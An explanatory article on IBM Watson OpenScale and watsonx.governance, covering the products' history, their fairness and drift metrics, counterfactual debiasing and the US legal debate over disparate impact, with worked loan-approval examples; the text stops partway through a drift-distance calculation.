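# IBM Watson OpenScale and watsonx.governance: software for monitoring bias and drift in deployed AI

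## What IBM sold, and how OpenScale became part of watsonx.governance

IBM Watson OpenScale is commercial software for monitoring deployed machine-learning models. It records a model's inputs and predictions, uses them to compute measures of fairness and accuracy, raises an alert when a measure crosses a limit, and explains individual predictions. IBM aimed it at businesses whose models make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. IBM began selling the service in 2018, and since December 2023 has also sold its functions as part of a larger product, watsonx.governance, which covers language models and AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software).

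### Why a model needs monitoring after release

A bank might train a model on its past loans. Each record includes facts about the borrower, such as age, income, existing debts and loan size, and whether the borrower repaid. The model learns to label new applications "approve" or "deny", with a confidence score for each. The bank tests the model on past loans that it kept out of the training data, is satisfied with the results, and connects the model to its online application form. The model is now deployed, which means it receives real cases and returns predictions.

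The bank tested its model on past data. Interest rates may have risen since then, so that an income that once covered the repayments no longer does. Or the bank may start advertising to students and receive applicants unlike those in its records. The model still applies the rule it learned in training, so its errors may grow or fall more heavily on one group, even though it returns answers in the usual format and time. Other faults are present from the start. Jeff Welser, who ran IBM's Almaden research laboratory, told SiliconANGLE for *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making* (2018) that a company with very large data sets might not notice a slight gender bias.

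The bank usually cannot count the model's mistakes week by week. The ground-truth label, or correct answer, for a loan is whether the borrower repays. The bank learns this months or years later, and never learns it for applicants it turned away. It can check approval rates at once because that needs only the predictions, but to check accuracy it must wait for labels or use an estimate.

### One application's path through the system

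Suppose a 23-year-old with an income of $31,000 a year asks to borrow $12,000. The bank's website sends these values to the model, which returns "deny" with a confidence of 0.64.

OpenScale can monitor a model that doesn't run on IBM's machines. insideHPC's *IBM Unveils AI OpenScale to Accelerate Ai Adoption*, a report on the October 2018 announcement, lists Amazon's SageMaker and Microsoft's AzureML among the supported hosts, alongside IBM's own, and says OpenScale also supports the common open-source toolkits for building models. A bank, for example, can leave its model where it is and register it with OpenScale. In TechTarget's *IBM Watson OpenScale*, Swaminathan Chandrasekaran of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, an early user, said he wanted to register models through an interface that let his own software specify the model, where it was running and what to monitor.

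OpenScale then stores the applicant's values together with the model's answer. These records are called payload data, and nearly everything the product reports about a deployed model is based on them. According to insideHPC, the software also logs every version of the model and all the training data. The version matters if the bank replaces its model in June and an auditor asks in September about a refusal in May, because the earlier version made that decision. The software can compare new applicants with the training data.

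The next component is a monitor, a program that reads a batch of payload data and computes one kind of measure, such as fairness or drift (a change in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy after training). IBM's developer guide *Watson OpenScale* describes running such evaluations on a schedule and comparing the results with thresholds the user sets. It gives fairness across age groups as an example. The bank might name applicants under 25 as the monitored group, those 25 and over as the reference group, and approval as the favorable outcome. It would then choose how far the younger group's approval rate may fall below the older group's before the software raises an alert.

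Our applicant's refusal cannot set off that alert by itself, because a gap in approval rates only shows up across many decisions. This qualifies one of the launch promises. IBM (2018) advertised a service that detects bias "at runtime - as decisions are being made". Where the fairness check runs on a schedule, the alert comes after the batch, and by then the bank may have sent out a good many refusals. (IBM also sold an automatic correction for individual predictions, which works on different lines.)

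Alerts appear on a dashboard. TechTarget reported that business users get a digest, while data scientists can investigate further, for example by comparing the training data with the data the model receives in use. Staff can also select our applicant's record and request an explanation of the decision. IBM promised that explanations would list the factors that pushed the decision either way, and that the service would recommend data to add to a model in which it had found bias. An alert does not change the model, and the bank still decides whether to retrain it, replace it, loosen the threshold or do nothing.

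### The paid service and the free toolkit

On 19 September 2018, IBM announced a paid monitoring service that ran on its cloud and AI Fairness 360, a free, open-source library of algorithms, code and tutorials from its research division. The library is for researchers and data scientists who want to build bias checks into their own work. They write a program that calls one of its functions on a data set or a model's output, and the function returns a number or an altered data set or model. They have to provide logging, scheduling, alerts and dashboards themselves. The paid service supplied all of these for people who do not write code, and IBM presented the dashboards as a way of "reducing dependency on specialized AI skills".

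Anyone can inspect the code of the AI Fairness 360 library and rerun its methods on public data. A study that does so tests the library but not OpenScale, whose monitors each customer configures for its own model and runs on its own private records.

*IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Google had shown a tool similar to IBM's a week earlier, Accenture had released one over the summer, and Microsoft had said it would follow. Ruchir Puri, the chief technology officer of IBM Watson (IBM's brand for its AI products), told Vanian that IBM's tool differed partly because it was made for business people. No outside organization had formally reviewed any of the tools, so nobody could check how well IBM's worked compared with the others. IBM had itself been criticized for bias, as researchers had shown that its facial-recognition software identified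 lighter-skinned men more accurately than darker-skinned women.

IBM based its sales argument on its own survey of 5,000 executives, in which 82 percent said their companies were considering AI, 60 percent feared legal liability, and 63 percent lacked the staff to manage the technology with confidence. IBM expected buyers because of these figures, but they are not evidence that the software reduced anyone's liability.

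### Three names in five months

The service had no proper name at launch, and IBM referred only to its "Trust and Transparency capabilities". IBM announced AI OpenScale in October 2018 and made it generally available on 14 December. The package included a trial version of NeuNetS, a tool that builds neural networks automatically. NeuNetS had little to do with monitoring and was aimed at companies without the engineers to build their own networks.

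By its Think conference in February 2019, IBM was calling the product Watson OpenScale. TechTarget noted that the launch had drawn little public attention, but at the conference IBM was demonstrating the software throughout the hall. IBM also announced that OpenScale now ran on IBM Cloud Private for Data, a platform that customers can install on their own premises. This matters to banks because the payload data consists of people's financial details. KPMG had launched AI in Control, a management framework that used OpenScale but did not depend on it. Chandrasekaran acknowledged that some areas were "not natural to OpenScale" and that KPMG had to work around them.

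In 2019 IBM added recommended bias monitors and drift detection, which largely defined the later product. Users had previously chosen which attributes to check from their own knowledge, so they got no warning about any they overlooked. Hellard's *IBM to snuff out AI bias with updated Watson OpenScale* reported that the updated software looked for sex, ethnicity, marital status and age among a model's attributes and suggested monitoring the ones it found. IBM was working with the compliance firm Promontory to expand the list. Drift detection was meant to help customers judge when a model had strayed far enough from its original behavior to need retraining or replacing.

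### What watsonx.governance added

OpenScale's original monitors suit models that return a category or a number, but a large language model (LLM) returns text, so there is no approval rate to measure. Companies were buying LLMs in quantity by 2023, and on 14 November of that year IBM (2023) announced watsonx.governance, with monitoring for "fairness, bias, drift, and new LLM metrics". It went on sale on 5 December as the third part of IBM's watsonx range, after watsonx.ai for building models and watsonx.data for storing data.

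Much of watsonx.governance was older software combined into one product. IBM's documentation for version 2.3.1 lists its parts: the capabilities of Watson OpenScale; those of AI Factsheets, which keeps a record of each model's history; the model-risk features of OpenPages; and governance features for generative AI. OpenPages is governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which companies use to record their risks, controls, approvals and legal duties.

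Before a model goes live, an employee using watsonx.governance opens an entry for a "use case", such as consumer lending, in an inventory of the bank's AI systems. An attached factsheet holds details of the model and its development, and a workflow sends the entry to a risk officer for approval. Once the model is running, the monitors' results are added to the same file. The inventory is meant to record which models the bank has and who approved them, whereas OpenScale could report only on models that somebody had connected to it. Version 2.1, released that December, extended risk assessment and approval workflows to models in Amazon SageMaker (IBM, 2024).

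The first measures for language models were fairly basic. ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* lists checks for harmful language and personal information in a model's inputs and outputs, along with throughput (requests handled in a given time) and latency (time taken per request). The 2024 release added Evaluation Studio, which assesses several AI systems at once, and guardrails, which filter live traffic. A guardrail can remove a harmful passage before anyone reads it, whereas a monitor scores the passage afterwards.

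In June 2025, IBM introduced "evaluation nodes", steps that a developer builds into an agent to measure its performance (IBM, 2025). The three metrics it named, context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance, suit systems that look up documents before they answer. Suppose the bank runs an assistant that searches its policy documents, and a customer asks whether there is a fee for repaying a personal loan early.

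| Metric | What it measures | A failure in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Whether the retrieved passages bear on the question | The search returns the fee rules for mortgages |
| Faithfulness | Whether the retrieved passages support the answer | The passages mention no fee, and the assistant quotes one of 2% |
| Answer relevance | Whether the answer addresses the question | The assistant explains how to apply for a loan |

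Separate scores help a developer find the cause of a bad answer, as IBM intended. If the search wrongly returns the mortgage rules and the assistant summarizes them correctly, faithfulness will be high and context relevance low, so the fault lies in the search. An answer with a high faithfulness score can still be wrong if, for example, it repeats errors from a policy document that is two years out of date.

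IBM's announcement gives no formula for any of the three. Evaluation tools generally score such metrics from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. Some count the words that an answer shares with the retrieved passages, some turn both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compute how close the lists are, and others have a second language model grade the answer. In one common version of faithfulness, the grader splits the answer into separate statements and calculates the fraction that the passages support, so three out of four gives 0.75. Each method has a weakness. Word counts, for example, penalize a correct paraphrase, and a grading model makes mistakes. A bank that sets an alert at 0.7 therefore needs to know which method produced the score. Approval rates are easier to check because anyone with the payload data can recalculate them.

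In the same announcement, IBM tied the product more closely to Guardium AI Security, its tool for protecting AI models and the data they use. Version 2.1 had first linked the two. Guardium gained the ability to search cloud accounts, code repositories and embedded systems for unregistered AI, and anything it finds can trigger a governance workflow in watsonx.governance. It also runs automated red teaming, which simulates attacks to look for weaknesses. IBM called the combination an industry first and said the links for the newer functions would arrive over the rest of 2025.

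### Where OpenScale stands now

IBM still offers both OpenScale and watsonx.governance. According to IBM's current documentation page, also titled *Watson OpenScale*, which covers version 5.4.0, customers can install OpenScale as part of watsonx.governance or as a separate service that evaluates only machine-learning models. A bank that has a loan model but no chatbot could reasonably choose the separate service.

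New features, however, go to watsonx.governance. Both products are part of Software Hub 5.4, the mid-2026 edition of the platform on which customers run IBM's data and AI services themselves. The release notes list only "various fixes" for OpenScale 5.4.0, while watsonx.governance 2.4.0 gained custom guardrail detectors, support for IBM's mainframes, and inventory entries for agents and the tools they use. The notes mark several other services as deprecated, meaning IBM plans to withdraw them, but not OpenScale. One set of release notes is weak evidence of a strategy, but these notes are consistent with IBM maintaining OpenScale and no longer developing it much under its own name.

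IBM began replacing the OpenScale name earlier on its hosted cloud. According to IBM's *What's new*, the company deprecated the legacy plan for OpenScale in its Frankfurt region in October 2024, when the watsonx.governance plan became available there. Seven months later, IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* still used the older name when it announced a feature for language-model prompts in the "Watson OpenScale UI".

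IBM's announcements in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about agents, and they put much of the control over agents in products other than watsonx.governance. On 27 October IBM (2026) introduced verified identities for agents in HashiCorp Vault, its software for managing passwords and other credentials. It also gave watsonx Orchestrate, its product for building and running agents, the functions for discovering, containing and evaluating them, including those on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's platforms. Both Orchestrate and watsonx.governance now have functions for evaluating agents. *AI Governance Controls Embedded by IBM, Google, Credo AI* (Blake, 2026) describes a late-2026 update to watsonx.governance that finds more kinds of AI systems, uses AI to assess compliance evidence, and connects to IBM's coding tool, Bob. These details are tentative because the article is a short round-up on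 a trade site and cites no IBM document.

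## How the software measures and corrects bias

The fairness monitor compares how often a model gives the favorable outcome to two groups of people. It also changes the group in each person's record and reruns the model to see whether the prediction changes. If the customer switches on debiasing, the software offers a replacement for each prediction it flags as biased.

### Choosing groups and computing the ratio

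The bank picks a feature to check, such as sex or age, and names the monitored group, the favorable outcomes and an alert threshold. According to IBM's *Fairness evaluations*, everyone outside the monitored group falls into the reference group. The bank also sets a minimum number of records so that the monitor does not evaluate the model on only a few.

By default the monitor runs every hour and computes only one metric, the disparate impact ratio, as IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale* explains. The formula is:

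disparate impact ratio = (favorable outcomes in monitored group ÷ people in monitored group) ÷ (favorable outcomes in reference group ÷ people in reference group)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the model approves 70 of the men and 50 of the women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 50% divided by 70%, or about 71%. A bank with an 80% threshold would count that as a failure.

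IBM also offers metrics that compare the model's errors between groups, such as the difference in false negative rates. In lending, a false negative is an applicant the model refused who would have repaid. These metrics need ground-truth labels, which the bank never gets for the people it turned away.

Some of IBM's guidance on reading the scores contradicts its own formulas. IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* lists 0 as the best possible score and the point at which both groups have equal odds. But under the formula on the same page, equal approval rates give 1, and 0 means the model approved nobody in the monitored group. *Fairness evaluations* makes a similar error with statistical parity difference, which subtracts the reference group's approval rate from the monitored group's. In the illustration, that is 50% minus 70%, or -20 points, because the monitored group was approved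 less often, yet the guidance describes a negative number as a benefit to that group. Staff should use the formulas when setting alerts.

### Swapping each person's group

The method in IBM's *Calculating fairness* adds a second comparison to the plain ratio. Every hour the monitor takes the last N records from the payload data, where the user chooses N. It copies each woman's record, changes only "female" to "male" in the copy, and sends the copy to the model. It does the reverse with each man's record. The monitor then adds the copies to the originals and compares the groups again.

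In the illustration, suppose the model would approve 60 of the men if their records said "female", and 58 of the women if their records said "male". The bottom row of the table shows what happens if the model does not use sex at all.

| Records | Approved as men | Approved as women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload data only | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 71% |
| Payload data plus swapped copies | 128 of 200 (64%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 86% |
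| The same, if the model ignores sex | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100% |

The enlarged data contain the same 200 people twice, once as men and once as women. Differences in income or debt therefore cancel out, and the 86% measures only the effect of recorded sex on the decisions. The 71% measures the gap in what applicants actually received, whatever its cause. Of that 20-point gap, sex accounts for 9 points on average and other features for 11.

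In the table, women would need an approval rate of 64% for a score of 100%. IBM calls this rate "perfect equality". A score above 100% means that the model favors the monitored group.

Only one of the two ratios passes the 80% threshold. According to *Calculating fairness*, the software uses the swapped copies as well as the payload data to judge whether a model is biased, so this bank might get no alert. Its staff could still find the lower ratio on the dashboard, which in IBM's training exercise *OpenScale Manual Config Part 2* has separate views for the payload data, the payload data with swapped copies, the training data and the debiased predictions.

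The IBM patent application *Batch Scoring Model Fairness* (Bhide, Chamarthy and Mundhe, 2022) explains the reason for swapping. Manish Bhide is OpenScale's chief architect, according to IBM's profile of him, *Manish Bhide*. In the application's example, an insurer's model rejects all 60 claims from customers aged 18 to 24, who all have a history of frequent, problematic claims. It approves all 40 claims from older customers, who have no such history. The plain ratio is 0, but the inventors argue that the model is deciding accurately and that the insurer would not want to change it. If the model uses only claims history, swapping ages changes no decisions, and the ratio on the enlarged data is 100%.

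That reasoning settles a legal question too quickly. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that falls harder on one group without enough justification. The ratio on the enlarged data is called disparate impact, but it comes closer to measuring disparate treatment. A court hearing the young customers' complaint could still ask whether the insurer needed to rely so heavily on claims history, but the swap removes the gap that would have prompted that question.

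The swap has technical limits too. For age, the patent application describes replacing a value such as 20 with a random value from the reference group, such as 40. The altered record may describe an unlikely person, such as a 60-year-old with two years of work history, and the model may have seen few such people in training. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a model that refuses ten women because of their sex and approves ten others because of it would score 100%.

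Each swapped copy also requires another request to the model. Bhide and colleagues mention a telecommunications company whose model takes 80 million records in one batch. They propose testing swapped copies of only a small sample, perhaps 0.1%, and training a second model on the results to predict which of the remaining records would show bias.

### Bias through correlated features

A model can disadvantage women without receiving anyone's sex, for example by marking down part-time work, which is more common among women. The payload ratio could then be 71%, while the ratio on the enlarged data would be 100%. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) reports a similar effect with ethnicity. The researchers added simulated bias to real decisions on mortgage applications and trained a model on the result. The model reproduced the bias even when they withheld ethnicity from it.

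IBM has a separate check, called indirect bias detection, for models that do not use attributes such as sex or race directly. The bank supplies the attribute as an extra field, and the software looks for features that correlate with it. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations for indirect bias* gives the example of postal codes that track race. The check needs more than 4,000 records, and the extra fields must be in both the training data and the payload data. The results page lists the stand-in features, the strength of each correlation, and the number of favorable outcomes for each group, according to IBM's *Viewing fairness results for indirect bias*. Someone at the bank must then decide whether a stand-in feature, such as part-time work, is a good enough reason to refuse a loan.

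The product's documented check for indirect bias works only if the bank supplies the extra field. An IBM patent, *Automatic correction of indirect bias in machine learning models* (Bhide, Puri and Chamarthy, 2021), distinguishes two cases. In the first, the bank leaves an applicant's gender out of the model but has it in the customer's profile. In the second, the model disadvantages people with a particular first language, but the bank has never recorded anyone's language. The patent proposes using outside data for the second case.

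US lenders often cannot supply data on protected attributes such as race because, outside mortgage lending, they are not allowed to collect it when a person applies for a loan, according to *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021). A bank might estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in those estimates would affect its fairness figures.

The software can also miss bias against combined groups, such as Black women. Suppose a model approves 60% of Black women and white men, and 80% of Black men and white women, with equal numbers in all four groups. The approval rate is then 70% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants alike, so separate checks on sex and race find no bias. In March 2020 a user asked IBM to extend indirect bias detection to combined features, and IBM marked the request "not under consideration" (IBM's *Composite protected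 feature indirect bias detection* (2020)).

### The argument over the four-fifths rule

Bhide and colleagues give 0.8 as the typical threshold, and *Fairness evaluations* lists 0.8 as the lower bound for "impact score", a metric with the same formula. The number matches the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group.

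Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that software developers have turned a regulator's screening test into a definition of fairness. Agencies with limited staff use the rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. A ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find unlawful disparate impact. The court first asks whether the comparison group is appropriate and whether the gap is statistically significant. The employer or lender can then argue that its practice serves a business need, and regulators may ask whether another model would meet that need with less discrimination.

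Courts prefer significance tests because they account for sample size. If men and women had the same underlying chance of approval, a gap as wide as 70 out of 100 against 50 out of 100 would arise by luck less than 1% of the time. Approval rates of 7 out of 10 and 5 out of 10 give the same 71% ratio, but a gap that wide would arise by luck quite often in such a small sample. A fixed threshold treats the two cases alike, so the monitor's minimum sample size matters.

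The result also depends on which outcome the user counts. If a model approves 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 92%, well above the threshold, but the model refuses women five times as often as men.

Watkins and colleagues surveyed several toolkits, including IBM's free AI Fairness 360, but not OpenScale. IBM could fairly reply that OpenScale's users set the threshold themselves. A bank can set it at 95%, or at 100% to get an alert whenever the monitored group does worse at all. IBM's training exercise allows a difference of only 5%.

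This answers the complaint about the number 0.8 but not the complaint about the ratio, because a stricter threshold doesn't account for business need or identify the right comparison group. People also tend to keep using suggested thresholds. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked up the 80% threshold in AI Fairness 360 and used it even though he or she was working in Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit that recommends no threshold. DataRobot, a competitor of IBM, also sets its fairness threshold to 0.8 by default. Andrews notes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article on a World Privacy Forum report, that US employment officials have themselves warned against judging a selection process by the rule alone.

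Federal agencies also now do much less to enforce the law behind the rule. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies (Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October two civil-society groups sued the Bureau for removing or narrowing protections in Regulation B, which implements the main US law against discrimination in lending. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the suit (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, a US bank with a ratio of 71% is less likely to face a federal inquiry than it was when IBM launched the product.

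### Replacing predictions judged biased

IBM's debiasing uses the same swap to propose different decisions. It has two forms, which IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions* calls passive and active.

Passive debiasing works on past records. Each hour, the software trains a second model to predict where the bank's model is likely to be biased, and applies it to the latest records. The software then changes the applicant's group in the flagged records and gets new predictions from the bank's model. The dashboard shows what the fairness score would have been with the corrected predictions. The bank has already decided these applications, so the corrections don't change its decisions.

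For active debiasing, the bank's website sends applications to an IBM address, or endpoint, which passes them on to the bank's model. If the software classifies the model's denial of the 23-year-old's $12,000 loan application as biased, it changes the age to one in the reference group and runs the model again. If the result is now "approve", the endpoint returns that as the debiased prediction, alongside the original "deny". The bank's own software has to decide which one to use. This process changes the prediction without changing the model, although IBM describes it as "changing the model in real time".

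In the loan illustration, suppose the model would approve eight of the 50 refused women if their records said they were men, and debiasing approves all eight. The women's approval rate rises to 58% and the payload ratio to 83%, above the threshold. The remaining 12-point gap comes from other features, which the swap does not change. If the model never used sex, swapping it would change no decisions and the ratio would stay at 71%.

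Debiasing is now optional and, according to IBM's documentation as of July 2026, off by default for new deployments. An older IBM page, *Reviewing results from a Fairness evaluation*, describes passive debiasing as something OpenScale does "by itself, automatically, every hour". IBM still recommends that applications call the debiasing endpoint directly, but to fix the underlying problem it tells customers to build a new version of the model by having staff label the biased records by hand and retraining the model with them.

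IBM also supplies the FairScore transformer, which adjusts a model's probability scores toward a chosen fairness goal, such as equal approval rates (IBM's *Metrics computation using Python SDK*). When the goal is equal approval rates, it can reduce gaps that come from correlated features. Customers have to run it through code.

### The published algorithm and its test

IBM researchers published a method that closely matches this description in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018). The paper lists two of its authors, Bhide and Ruchir Puri, at the IBM Watson AI Platform. A later IBM patent application, *Post-Hoc Improvement of Instance-Level and Group-Level Prediction Metrics* (2023), describes the same method using the terms "payload data" and "customer model". IBM's *Frequently asked questions* also divides OpenScale's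 debiasing into a learning phase and an application phase, as the paper does. The product's code may still differ from the published algorithm.

The algorithm starts with a sample of people from the monitored group. For each person it computes a bias score:

bias score = probability of the favorable outcome as a member of the reference group − probability as a member of the monitored group

If the model gives the 23-year-old a 36% chance of approval and a 55% chance with the age changed to 40, the score is 0.19. The algorithm marks the people with the highest scores as biased cases. It sets the cutoff so that correcting those cases would bring the disparate impact ratio into an acceptable range. It then trains a detector, a small model, to recognize similar people. If the detector flags a new applicant from the monitored group, the algorithm returns the prediction the applicant would have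 received as a member of the reference group, and it leaves all other predictions unchanged.

Lohia and colleagues give two reasons for using a detector instead of swapping every new applicant's group. A customer may pay for every prediction, and testing several attributes with several values each would require many predictions. The cutoff also prevents overcompensation, because the algorithm corrects only the strongest cases. The method doesn't need ground-truth labels, which is an advantage for a lender.

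Tests of the bias-correction method used three public datasets: 45,222 US census records, 1,000 German credit records, and 6,167 records from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending. Each dataset had two protected attributes, giving six problems, one per attribute. Each problem used 25 random splits of the data, with 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The tests compared the method with two methods from AI Fairness 360. Reject option classification changes only uncertain predictions, giving the monitored group the favorable outcome and the reference group the unfavorable one. Equalized odds post-processing flips randomly chosen predictions to equalize the groups' error rates.

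The detector's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on biased cases and on unbiased ones. It was above 0.85 on all six problems when the underlying model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the lowest figure was about 0.80. The new method always improved the disparate impact ratio, and it preserved the models' accuracy better than the other two methods did. Reject option classification did better than the new method on disparate impact in five of the six problems, though it lost more accuracy on the census data.

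These are good results for a method that works without labels, but the inventors tested it themselves on standard research data. The detector's score also measures agreement with the swap test, so it cannot reveal bias that the swap misses. A follow-up, *Priority-Based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, 2021), corrected the cases with the largest bias scores first. On a set of criminal sentencing records, this required changing 784 decisions, compared with 1,163 for the earlier method.

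### Whether a lender may change decisions by group

The swap has a plausible legal defense because it removes a difference in treatment: a woman gets the result that the model would have given a man with the same record. But the software has to use her sex to make the swap, and in the published algorithm only the monitored group can benefit.

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that adjusting scores by group is disparate treatment even if the software infers a person's group from other data. Many of the legal tests depend on the intent to treat groups differently, and the source of the group information is irrelevant to that intent.

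Much of the US debate concerns *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. Some lawyers conclude that nobody may correct an algorithm for bias once it is in use. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) disagrees, because the firefighters had relied on a one-time test, whereas a company may revise an algorithm continually. This argument is stronger for retraining a model than for overriding one applicant's result.

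*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also finds that changes to a model's outputs are harder to justify than changes made before or during training. US law forbids employers to adjust individual test scores by race. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Marschall* that a preference based on a protected attribute must not be absolute and unconditional. The paper suggests allowing corrections to outputs if a person reviews the cases of particular legal interest. IBM's 2023 patent application includes a component that could accommodate this review, an "arbiter" that chooses between the original and the debiased prediction based on user feedback.

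US regulators have become less supportive of lending that considers group membership. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged credit programs for underserved communities (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

The debiasing endpoint may be of little use to many US lenders. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* states that consumer banks may not use protected attributes to train a model or make a decision. If a bank complies by leaving sex out of its model's inputs, the endpoint always returns the original prediction. A bank whose model does use sex as an input needs a new model.

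## How the software estimates drift and explains decisions

OpenScale's drift monitors estimate a model's accuracy before the bank learns who repaid, and measure how much new applications differ from the training data. The software also offers staff several kinds of explanation for why the model refused a particular person.

### Estimating accuracy with a second model

The original drift monitor, which IBM added in 2019, trains a second model to recognize the kinds of case that the bank's model gets wrong. In the example in IBM's *Drift metrics*, the first model is right on 90% of its test cases. The second model trains on the cases the first got right and the cases it got wrong, and learns to tell them apart. It then sorts new records in the same way. If 200 of 1,000 new records resemble the past errors, the monitor estimates that accuracy has fallen to 80%, a drop of 10 points:

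estimated accuracy = (records analyzed − records resembling past errors) ÷ records analyzed

drop in accuracy = accuracy in testing − estimated accuracy

According to IBM, the bank chooses how large a drop triggers an alert, with a minimum of 5%. The software groups the suspect records by the features that contributed to the drop and rates each feature's effect as large, some or small. Staff might find that most of the suspect records come from students with short work histories. IBM advises labeling these records by hand and retraining the model, as it does for biased records, but a lender that labels them before the loans fall due is guessing who will repay.

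The second model also makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 70% of the first model's errors and 10% of the correct predictions. If nothing has changed since testing, 1,000 applications contain 100 errors, and the second model flags 70 of these plus 90 correct predictions. The raw count of 160 would put accuracy at 84% instead of 90%, enough for a false alert at the 5% threshold. IBM says the monitor uses the training data for calibration, which could correct for this. The software also turns off the accuracy estimate if the second model doesn't meet IBM's quality standards.

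Lenders have a further problem because their training data consist of loans they granted. The second model is therefore trained only on errors for people they accepted, while the payload data include everyone who applies.

### Counting records that break old patterns

The original monitor's other measure, the drop in data consistency, is the share of new records that break at least one pattern in the training data. If 10 of 100 records do so, the drop is 10%. (IBM's description of the formula has the fraction upside down, but its example is right.)

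The software learns these patterns as rules about one or two columns of data. IBM's sample file covers 5,000 loans, nearly all for amounts between 250 and 11,676. A request for 12,000 is slightly outside that range, though the rule allows some margin. The upper limit is only 7,200 for customers with overdrawn checking accounts, so a request for 9,000 from one of them satisfies the general rule but breaks the narrower one. Other rules flag categories that never appeared in the training data and combinations that rarely did, such as a customer with neither a checking account nor any past credit.

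This check is good at catching faulty data. If the bank's website starts sending monthly income where the model expects annual income, many records will fall outside the usual range at once. But the model's prediction for an unusual record isn't necessarily wrong. A very rich applicant may break several rules and still be easy to judge.

### When the right answers change

Neither measure can detect a change in the right answers if the applications look the same as before. Suppose a recession begins, and some people who would once have repaid now lose their jobs after borrowing. When they apply, their ages, incomes and debts match those of earlier borrowers. Of 1,000 new applications, 100 resemble the model's past errors, the same share as in testing, so the monitor still estimates 90% accuracy. If another 100 borrowers whom the model rates as safe will now default, the true figure is 80%,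 which the bank discovers when they miss payments.

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, and concept drift is a change in the link between inputs and correct answers. Companies often have no labels, so they use data drift as a stand-in for performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025). The limit also applies beyond IBM. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume the link between inputs and answers has stayed the same.

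*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the problem with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through Lending Club, an online lender. When the simulation changed only the loans' outcomes, four measures of drift in the model's inputs and scores did not change, because none of them uses the outcomes. The measures did respond when the simulation changed the inputs too.

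A real recession would probably also change some inputs, for example by lowering applicants' incomes. The monitor might then raise an alert, but the size of the estimated drop would not show how many more borrowers would default. Solozobov puts the wait for final outcomes in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. Missed payments give a bank partial evidence sooner, at least for the loans it granted.

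### The second generation of drift monitor

IBM introduced a new set of drift measures called "drift v2" in June 2023, according to the 2023 edition of IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale*. The software summarizes the training data once and compares each batch of payload data with that summary. IBM's *Drift v2 evaluations* describes the main measures.

| Measure | What the software compares | How it expresses the change |
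|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The model's confidence scores in training and in use | Total variation distance, overlap coefficient |
| Feature drift | The values of important inputs, such as income | Total variation distance, overlap coefficient, Jensen-Shannon distance |
| Model quality drift | Accuracy on the training data and estimated accuracy in use | Drop in accuracy |
| Embedding drift (language models) | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts | Share of outliers, found with cosine and Euclidean distance |

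Model quality drift is the successor to the original accuracy estimate. Its second model receives the first model's confidence scores as well as the applicant's details. This should help, since a loan denial made with a confidence of 0.51 is more likely to be wrong than one made with 0.95. The second model still learns from past errors, so the recession would distort its estimates in the same way.

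The software calculates output drift separately for each possible prediction. If a model predicts an amount instead of a category, the software compares the predicted amounts (IBM, *Output drift evaluation metric*, 2025).

For feature drift, the software first classifies each numeric input as discrete, like the number of children, or continuous, like income. According to IBM's *Feature drift evaluation metric* (2025), an input is discrete if it has fewer distinct values than the base-2 logarithm of the total number of values. With 5,000 records, that logarithm is about 12.3, so an input with 12 distinct values counts as discrete and one with 13 as continuous.

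### Measuring the distance between two sets of data

Suppose 50% of the loans in the training data were for cars, 30% for home repairs and 20% for paying off other debts. Among new applications, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. For each purpose, b is the training share, p is the new share, and m is the average of the two.

| Loan purpose | Training share (b) | New share (p) | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
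| Car | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Home repairs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Other debts | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

½ × Σ |p − b| = ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20

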